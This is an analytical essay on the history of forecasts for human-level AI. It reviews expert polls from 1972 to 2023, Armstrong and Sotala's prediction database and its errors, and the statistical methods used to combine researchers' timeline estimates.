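Moravec had a graph of the rising computing power available, but no graph of the power needed for AGI, which falls as knowledge grows. The two lines must eventually cross, but nobody can say when without knowing where the falling line is. The human brain can't be used to locate it, because evolution built the brain by methods very different from an engineer's. Yudkowsky compared Moravec's method to noting that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

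He also pointed out that people had foreseen nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Some thought they were 50 years away when they were two, and others had expected them decades too soon.

The argument rules out a confident date but not a probability distribution. Yudkowsky's character in the dialogue recommends one for anyone who can't find a sharper model, as long as they remember that it describes their own ignorance. But he objects to centring a wide distribution on a bad calculation. When another character proposes keeping Moravec's 2010 as the middle of the curve, with a large error on either side, he refuses because wide margins don't make the number relevant to the question.

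But he offers no better way to choose a median, and he needed one in 2013, when he rejected Shulman's as far too late. In doing so, he was judging the same unknown quantities. He could reply that rejecting a date takes less knowledge than proposing one. His list of surprising consequences was an argument of that kind, but Shulman didn't find most of them surprising.

Computer chess, Muehlhauser's example of a trend that worked, is a partial counterexample to "hardly ever". Forecasters could extrapolate playing strength itself, so they didn't have to guess how much computing power or knowledge a champion would need. People forecasting general intelligence had no such measure to extrapolate.

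## Polls of AI scientists and AGI researchers, 1972 to 2013

Without a trend to extrapolate, forecasters could still poll people who worked on AI and take the median answer. AI Impacts lists ten such polls between 1972 and 2013. Most were small and informal, and several took place at conferences where the AGI and Friendly AI communities met. Only Müller and Bostrom, in 2012 and 2013, asked AGI researchers and the most-cited AI scientists the same question.

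### Michie, AI@50 and Hanson

Donald Michie reported the first poll in *Nature* in 1973, in a few sentences and a graph. The 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. They chose whether a computing system would show adult human intelligence in 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom read the points on the graph as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. They label these figures percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. That would fit AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which describes a rough three-way split between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. It isn't clear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

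The median was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was further off than the median in almost all later surveys, which was usually 30 to 40 years. This doesn't fit early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Grace adds that the options were coarse, so people who thought 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The respondents also answered at a bad moment for the field, the year the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do*, his best-known attack on AI. When Grace wrote, almost three-quarters of the answers could still have come true. Now that 2022 has passed, only the 25 people who chose "more than 50 years" can still be right.

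The most sceptical answers of the period came from AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in July 2006. *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) lists the event's aims as celebrating the field's founding workshop of 1956, assessing progress since then and projecting where AI was going. Participants used wireless devices to vote on when machines would first "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, 23 were for a date within 50 years, 50 for a later date, and 50 for "never".

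The question's wording may account for some of this. It echoes the proposal for the 1956 workshop, and "every other aspect" is a very demanding standard. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* relays Muehlhauser's doubts that some voters may have thought the question covered consciousness and that many were probably students. Müller and Bostrom, who got the unpublished results from the organisers, confirm that graduate students attended, but so did every living participant of the 1956 workshop. The voters were less sceptical about neuroscience, with 51 of 110 saying that people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought within 50 years. Some of them apparently expected this understanding by 2056, but not a machine that met the "every other aspect" standard.

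Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked researchers about past progress instead. From 2012 he asked those he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. His own guess for methods based on probability was 5–10%, with no acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the replies he had collected by 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for language and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings, by contrast, said machines had already passed humans 20 years before in his field, constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions.

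A field that covers 10% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years needs another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covers 5% needs another 380. Hanson concluded in *AI Progress Estimate* that it was probably at least a century away and perhaps "a great many centuries".

The method has an advantage, since researchers know their field's past better than its future. But to say that a field has gone 5% of the way, they have to know the total distance, which is most of what a forecaster of AI doesn't know. The extrapolation also requires a constant pace, as AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* makes explicit. The replies Hanson received soon gave reason to doubt that the pace was constant. Nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed acceleration, but three people he asked in 2015 and 2016 had seen it within the previous two to five years. At Cardie's pace, machines would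 have matched people at language in about 2093, yet within ten years of her answer, millions of people were holding conversations with ChatGPT.

### The AGI-09 poll

Ben Goertzel polled his own community at its second full conference, in Washington in March 2009. He worked with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and with Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Only 21 people took part. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen said they were actively engaged in AI research.

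The questionnaire was more careful than the size of the sample suggests. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, adapted it from one that other researchers had used to collect climate scientists' judgements about aerosols. Each person gave a best guess for every milestone, along with the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%. The milestones were passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and going beyond human level altogether. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, give the group's median years for three of them:

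| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade pupil | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 50% column contains the best guesses, which one participant seems to have understood differently from everyone else.

The experts disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that none expected superhuman AI before the other three. The median forecasts put third-grade ability first, then the Turing test, then Nobel-quality work. Some experts thought Nobel-quality work would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human has to fake human irrationality and hide whatever it does better than people. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one expert who expected the third-grade milestone first because a program might pass the exam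 through "advances in natural language processing" without being as intelligent as a child.

The answers also depended on which Turing test participants had in mind. The pollsters told those who asked to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* finds it unclear how the others understood the term. Two people who agreed about AI could give dates decades apart if one pictured an hour of small talk and the other an interrogation by experts.

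The pollsters then asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Participants' forecasts changed by only a few years. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, which more money wouldn't produce. Several thought so much money would slow the field down, by turning researchers into administrators or by helping one school of thought to suppress the others. They also pointed to expensive failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s that relied on a single approach. Some of the results are hard to interpret because a typing error changed the sum to $1 billion in some places.

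Goertzel and colleagues argue that these doubts were very likely sincere, because the people expressing them would have been the first to receive the money. That is reasonable, but the doubters could still have been wrong. Many of them worked alone or in small groups on their own designs, which only makes sense if AGI depends more on ideas than on resources. Several recommended modest funding for a variety of groups instead, which would have suited them well.

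The answers varied widely. According to the blog post *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), which has the same title as the magazine article, 15 of the 21 participants expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s, but a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman AI. *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a Slashdot post by destinyland, reports that seven expected AI to do Nobel-quality work within 20 years, and five of them expected superhuman intelligence along with it. One participant thought that by about 2039 computers would do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour". Even the most pessimistic gave at least a 10% chance of reaching some of the milestones within a few decades.

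Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their results broadly agreed with two earlier polls. One was a 2007 online survey by Goertzel's colleague Bruce Klein, which drew 888 answers with a median between 2030 and 2050. The other was the AI@50 poll, but the claim that it agreed is hard to accept because 82% of its voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Klein's survey and the one by Goertzel and colleagues do agree, and both reached people who were already interested in AGI.

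AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect AGI researchers to name early dates. Those who think AGI is close are more likely to make it their career, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But AGI researchers had thought about the question more than almost anyone else, so their answers can't simply be dismissed as biased.

### The conference polls of 2011

Goertzel ran another survey after the AGI-11 conference, with James Barrat, a documentary maker who was writing a book on the dangers of AI. They emailed participants two questions, and 60 people replied out of more than 200 registrations. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half of the respondents thought AGI would arrive before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. So the median was probably in the 2030s.

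This poll reached almost three times as many people as the one in 2009 but is less informative. Respondents chose one of five periods, such as "2030-2049", so they could not express uncertainty. The question was about AGI "however I define it", so two people who chose the same period may have expected different kinds of machines. The second question, whether AGI would be good for humankind, allowed only "true" or "false", and about 85% chose "true". Many respondents used the comment box to complain about the options.

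In January of the same year, the Future of Humanity Institute held its Winter Intelligence conference on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an anonymous paper form there and got 35 back, a response rate of about 41%. The respondents came from a wider mix of fields than Goertzel's. Eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in other computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in fields ranging from neuroscience to literature. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

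The median years were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom called their participants somewhat more pessimistic than those at AGI-09, especially about the 90% date. Part of the difference may come from the definition, which requires much more than conversation. The AGI-09 median for Nobel-quality science, perhaps the closer comparison, was 2045.

Unlike Goertzel and Barrat, Sandberg and Bostrom published enough detail to show how much their participants disagreed. Participants gave the year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the middle half of their answers ran from 2040 to 2080. The earliest was 2030 and the latest 3050, and two more people's answers implied it would never happen. The survey also asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was at most five years away. The replies included rat-level intelligence,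 toddler-level intelligence, an emulated monkey brain, victory in a formal debate, and an AI that could do AI research as well as a human. One participant thought the milestone had already been reached.

One question on the form, whether IBM's Watson would beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was settled a month later. The median estimate of Watson's chances was 64.5%, and it won. That is mildly to the group's credit, but one result a month ahead is almost no evidence of how reliable its forecasts for 2050 are. Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the survey with "a large grain of salt", because the group was small and self-selected and included parties of visitors who presumably thought alike.

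The earliest median forecast of the period came from Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who questioned individual researchers in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts lists 37 answers, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 for the three probabilities. About half of the respondents worked on AGI. Kruel also set an easier target, since the machine had to match people only at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

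### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Polls of different people, with different definitions, can't show whether AGI researchers really expected AI sooner than other scientists did. Müller and Bostrom gave the same online form to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: the 88 participants of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most did no technical work and many were critical of big claims for AI. Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker.
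- AGI: the 111 participants of the AGI conference and the meeting on AGI's risks in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work.
- EETN: the roughly 250 members of the Greek AI association, which accepts only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's index of academic papers. They were older and more senior than the average academic, and many were American.

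Müller and Bostrom kept the form short to encourage people to finish it. Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI (for them, a machine as good as a typical human at most professions), hoping to make respondents think about what HLMI would require. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48% of respondents. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's systems, came fourth with 40%. The groups differed most on brain emulation, which was chosen by 46% of the AGI group and none of the TOP100. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave.

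The table shows the median years by which each group's members gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The last two columns give the mean and standard deviation of the 50% years.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Mean for 50% | Standard deviation for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 | 166 years |
| AGI | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 | 144 years |
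| EETN | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 | 200 years |
| TOP100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 | 110 years |
| All | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 | 153 years |

Some people belonged to more than one group. They received the form once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each group, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have responded.

All four 50% medians are within the range of 2034 to 2074 that Muehlhauser gave in 2014. The combined median of 2040 is the same as the AGI group's because that group supplied 42% of the replies. Without that group, the combined median would have been between 2048 and 2050, the lowest and highest medians of the other three groups. Müller and Bostrom's summary, "2040-2050", covers both results.

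The averages leave out respondents who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% year, too few to matter much, but 28 gave it for the 90% year. Among respondents who named a 90% year, half chose 2075 or earlier. If Müller and Bostrom had counted the "never" answers as the latest, the median of all 170 replies would have been the year by which 60% of the named dates fell, so the true median is probably later than 2075.

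### The gap between AGI researchers and the most-cited scientists

The AGI group's median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited scientists. The gap was two years for a 10% chance and five years for a 90% chance. The two groups' mean years for a 50% chance were nearly identical, with the AGI group's one year later.

The ten-year gap between AGI researchers and the most-cited scientists is small compared with the differences inside each group. The standard deviations are over a century, though a few very late answers inflate them. Müller and Bostrom's paper has no quartiles for the separate groups, but the Winter Intelligence poll gives a fairer idea of the usual spread. The middle half of its answers covered 40 years. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that people typically round their answers to a decade, so a ten-year gap is a single step for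 most respondents.

The gap may also be due to chance. Only 29 of the most-cited scientists and 72 AGI researchers replied, and their answers varied so widely that the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 27 years. Medians are steadier than means, but a few more replies from the most-cited scientists could still have moved their median by several years. The poll is compatible with AGI researchers expecting HLMI somewhat earlier, and also with no difference between the groups. It does not support the idea that leading AI scientists expected HLMI to take centuries while AGI enthusiasts expected it within decades.

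AI Impacts' list of surveys doesn't show the gap because it mistakenly gives the combined figures for all four groups (2022, 2040 and 2075) as the TOP100's.

The groups differed much more about what would follow. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within 30 years. They also asked for the probability of various long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The first two columns below are medians and the last is a mean.

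| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 8% |

The typical AGI researcher was nearly certain that superintelligence would follow within a generation, whereas the typical scientist in the most-cited group thought the odds were about even. Although the AGI researchers were more optimistic about the timing, they gave catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited scientists did. The philosophers and theorists of PT-AI gave dates close to the scientists', but their estimate of catastrophe was closer to the AGI researchers'.

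### Who was asked, and who answered

About two-thirds of the replies came from the pollsters' own circle, which is the most obvious objection to the sample. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences behind the PT-AI and AGI groups, and they acknowledge that people in these groups knew who was asking. They think this explains why the response rates were 49% and 65% for those groups but 10% and 29% for the other two. The email to the most-cited scientists also said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, so a scientist who found the subject silly had little reason to help.

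Müller and Bostrom anticipated this problem, and their letter asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Dreyfus still refused, answering that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and calling it a waste of time. If others felt the same way but did not reply, the published dates would be too early.

To test this, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and sent them personal emails urging them to respond. They left out the AGI group because they thought it was biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek group because they couldn't tell which members had replied. Three people responded. The one from PT-AI gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI that was later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from the TOP100 expected HLMI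 much sooner than the rest of their group, with an average 50% year of 2025.

Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry but acknowledged that their sample was too small for a confident judgement. That caveat deserves more weight than the finding, because 25 of the 28 ignored the personal appeal as well, and they are the people most likely to share Dreyfus's view. Among the most-cited scientists, 71 of 100 had not answered the original form, so the true median for all 100 could be almost anywhere.

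Muehlhauser, reviewing the evidence in 2016, nevertheless considered the TOP100 the best sample available. He wrote that the participants in most of the other polls were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or were not chosen by an objective criterion (for example, they happened to attend AI@50 or meet Robin Hanson). Only the TOP100 avoided all three problems. He wanted someone to repeat that poll every three to five years, try harder to get replies, and perhaps extend it to the 300 most-cited scientists.

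He also proposed bringing together people who had studied the question for years, such as those at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and AI scientists who had given very different answers, so that they could revise their estimates after hearing one another's. A questionnaire that asks only for years doesn't show why one eminent scientist answers 2030 and another 2100.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts, and they did not present their results as well-founded predictions. They concluded that if experts think superintelligence may come within decades and could turn out badly, someone should study the risks beforehand. That argument depends only on a fair number of informed people taking the possibility seriously, so it would hold equally well with a median forecast of 2040 or 2050.

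## A database of published predictions and what it showed

Scientists, philosophers and journalists have also made predictions about AI outside polls since 1950. The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect as many of these as they could, and they found 257. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala then analysed them.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) reported that people tended to predict AI was 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Friedenbach cited this study on LessWrong in 2014. The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet, but people still cite the 15-to-25-year figure.

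### How a statement became a date

Armstrong and Sotala counted any claim that narrows what one should expect of AI as a prediction, including the argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 indicated when human-level AI would arrive, and very few of those gave a year with a probability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data* (2012), lists his rules:

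- If the person gave a year for a 50% chance, he used that year.
- If the person gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the source was a poll, he took the median answer and counted the whole poll as one prediction.
- If the person dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because the two cases were about equally common.

In 1959, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989, with a midpoint of 1980.

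Other statements lose more information when they are converted to a single year. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts imagines one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but if both wrote in 2010, Armstrong's rules could turn "in" into 2110 and "within" into 2060.

Armstrong published the data and encouraged readers to make their own conversions. One entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by. He counted himself as a non-expert.

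### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Their standard deviation was 26 years, even excluding the seven dates after 2100.

The predictions showed more of a pattern in how far ahead they put AI. The distance was 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert", or 36% of the total. Twelve predictions were more than 75 years ahead, and half of the rest were between 15 and 30, according to Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a LessWrong post.

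One common explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the predictor's career.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent predictions probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

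### Simon, Good and Minsky

The best-known failed prediction is by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the usual date of 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser's second 2016 study for Open Philanthropy, on past AI forecasts, dates the prediction to 1960.

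Simon's prediction failed on either date, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage over machines in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He was discussing which jobs would be worth automating once machines were technically able to do them all.

Good is a clearer case because he kept moving his date. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Those dates were 16 and 24 years away, so both predictions fall within the cluster.

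A third famous failed prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. The article, by Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and credited its subject, the robot Shakey, with abilities it did not have.

Muehlhauser found sceptics in the same period. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He gave no date, so his remark can't count among the 95 predictions. Armstrong noticed that many early doubters also gave no date, because they called AI impossible. The early part of the database therefore overstates how optimistic people were.

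### When expert judgement is reliable

Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor predictions before they looked at any. They relied on research by the psychologist James Shanteau and others, who found that the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when they get quick feedback, perform the same task repeatedly and can break the problem into parts. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day whether it rained, and then make another forecast. It also helps if experts can analyse the problem objectively and other experts see it the same way.

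Human-level AI has never existed and will arrive only once, and until then forecasters get almost no feedback on their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found that AI forecasting clearly met only one of Shanteau's conditions, which was that people expect and tolerate some errors.

Forecasters could at least break the problem into parts, but few did. In his 2012 talk *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong complained that far too many just said they felt AI couldn't take longer than, say, 30 years.

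Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that will succeed if enough people keep at it, such as making a video game, and people can predict how long it will take fairly well from similar projects. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They thought its age suggested that a proof was probably not imminent, but they didn't think anyone could say much more about when one would come.

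Forecasters who used the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive, as Moravec did, assumed that steady work would be enough to build it, without showing that no new insight was needed.

Shanteau's conditions are less useful for choosing which expert to believe. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Its organisers, who included Minsky and Shannon, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. They had practical experience of computing, which had given them feedback on what computers could do, and they divided the problem sensibly, but they were still badly wrong.

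The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI, but in 1965 he correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that the methods of the day would fail to handle the ambiguity of human language. Armstrong and colleagues admit that by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. The Dartmouth group probably erred because their feedback came from other problems. Computers already did difficult mathematics, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence was harder.

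Armstrong advised being less certain in both directions. In 2012 his own 80% range for AGI was 5 to 100 years, or 2017 to 2112.

### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity between experts and non-experts as confirmation that expertise didn't help. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction. One of the options was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's intuition, without further reasons. That label applied to 62 entries and not to the other 33, the same numbers as the supposed experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

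As a result, Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Goertzel, who ran AI companies, was classed as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classed as an expert. It is therefore not surprising that the two groups gave similar dates.

AI Impacts had meanwhile cleaned up the data. Its researchers removed polls, duplicates, entries that weren't about general AI, some that looked biased, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added a few that Wang and Potter had missed, which brought the total to 65 predictions. They then sorted people by what they worked on and recorded the year by which each seemed to think AI was more likely than not to arrive.

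The table gives the medians for predictions made since 2000. The last two columns show Armstrong's own replacement for the faulty comparison, and they also include predictions made before 2000.

| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
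| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median AGI researcher expected AI 18 years earlier than the median of the other AI researchers, a larger gap than the ten years Müller and Bostrom found. In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts also compared people at the same rank within each group. The predictions of the most optimistic members of the two groups were about five years apart, while those of the most pessimistic were at least 60 years apart.

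These groups are tiny, and 54% of the AGI researchers is only seven people. AI Impacts had also not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their predictions earlier. A difference between the groups also doesn't show which one knew more. AI Impacts points out that if optimists are more likely to join a field, the field will expect success too soon even when everyone's guesses are wrong only at random.

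People who publish predictions are also unusual within their own field. AI Impacts compared the published dates with polls of similar people, and about half of the polls had medians roughly a decade later. For example, the median in a poll at the AGI-09 conference was 2040, compared with 2033 for published predictions by AGI researchers. The likely reason, which a LessWrong reader suggested in 2012, is that people are more inclined to talk about AI in public if they think it is coming soon.

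The predictions are not very independent either. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of the 65 predictions to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Wang and Potter worked for an institute with close ties to the last two groups, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with other contacts would have found a fairly different set of predictions.

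### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, relays the story that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. Each person's date reportedly matched the year that person would turn 70, but nobody kept her data.

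Sotala tested the idea on the predictions of human-level AI. He assumed that people would live to 80 and compared the date of each prediction with the predictor's expected death. In the published analysis, only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of that death. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 27 of the 46 people had predicted a date after their expected death.

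AI Impacts also checked whether older people in the corrected data gave much shorter estimates, as the law predicts. If the law held, a 30-year-old would put AI about 50 years away and a 60-year-old about 20. The correlation between age and predicted years until AI was −0.017, practically zero. The law could still be true of predictions about uploading, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

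### Is AI always 20 years away?

After the correction, Armstrong found that AGI researchers, other AI researchers and futurists all still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. That range is wider than before and covers only 36% of all the predictions, so most people who published a date did not put AI about 20 years away.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because short predictions fail sooner. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, three predictions from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000 have failed. Half of these six failures are 10-year predictions, although such predictions are a third of the total. The failures are therefore shorter on average than the predictions as a whole, even though people made the same mix of predictions each time.

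In *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, AI Impacts used an example like this to show that Armstrong and Sotala had drawn the wrong conclusion. If failed predictions look just like the full set, people's prediction habits have probably changed.

A direct comparison is fairer, and in that comparison AI Impacts found that people predicted human-level AI about equally far ahead before and after 2000. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period to establish that people always do this. The six predictions from before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away. Michie's 1972 poll covered about ten times as many people, and their median prediction was 50 years.

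The idea that experts always put AGI about two decades away is still popular. Sarma and colleagues write in their 2026 review that early expert surveys showed this tendency "regardless of when asked". They cite the 2014 paper, but its data were mostly statements people had chosen to publish rather than survey answers, and it counted each survey as a single prediction.

There is better evidence that the expected date used to move later. In 2016, Muehlhauser looked at a chart of past forecasts and judged by eye that the median had moved about one year later with every year that passed. Reasonable forecasters could have produced this pattern. Someone who gives AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year has a median forecast 20 years away. If AI doesn't arrive this year and she keeps the same yearly chance, her median next year will again be 20 years away. She would be wrong to keep it only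 if the field had made progress, or run into trouble, that should have changed the 3.4%.

More recent forecasters have not kept predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that the date by which AI researchers' combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. According to 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it was seven years away, in 2033.

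## Surveys of machine-learning researchers since 2016

The 13-year shift comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016. Unlike the older polls, it selects people for having published AI research rather than for attending a meeting about AGI, and its questions have hardly changed, so readers can compare rounds.

### How an answer becomes part of the forecast

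In 2016 the survey team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main ones in machine learning. By 2023 it was writing to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six venues. Each person gets a random selection of the questions, so the survey takes about 15 minutes. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour.

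Half of the respondents get fixed-probability questions and half get fixed-year questions, which for HLMI concerned the next 10, 20 and 40 years.

In 2023, the median answers to the fixed-probability questions were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). If a respondent gave these answers, they wouldn't show how likely she thought HLMI was by 2047, 24 years away. To estimate that, analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to her three points. They adjust two numbers, the curve's shape and scale, to bring it as close as possible to the probabilities she gave. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years, the curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at her three dates. It doesn't match all three exactly because adjusting two numbers is generally not enough to fit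 three points. For 2047, it gives 58%.

A second respondent gets the fixed-year form and answers 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which were the median answers to that form. A gamma curve close to his points gives 11%, 26% and 52%. The team then averages the curves year by year:

| Chance of HLMI by | 2033 | 2043 | 2050 | 2073 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 24% | 50% | 64% | 88% |
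| Second respondent | 11% | 26% | 36% | 63% |
| Average | 18% | 38% | 50% | 76% |

These two people's combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. The published date comes from combining all the respondents' curves in the same way.

### The results from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
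| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

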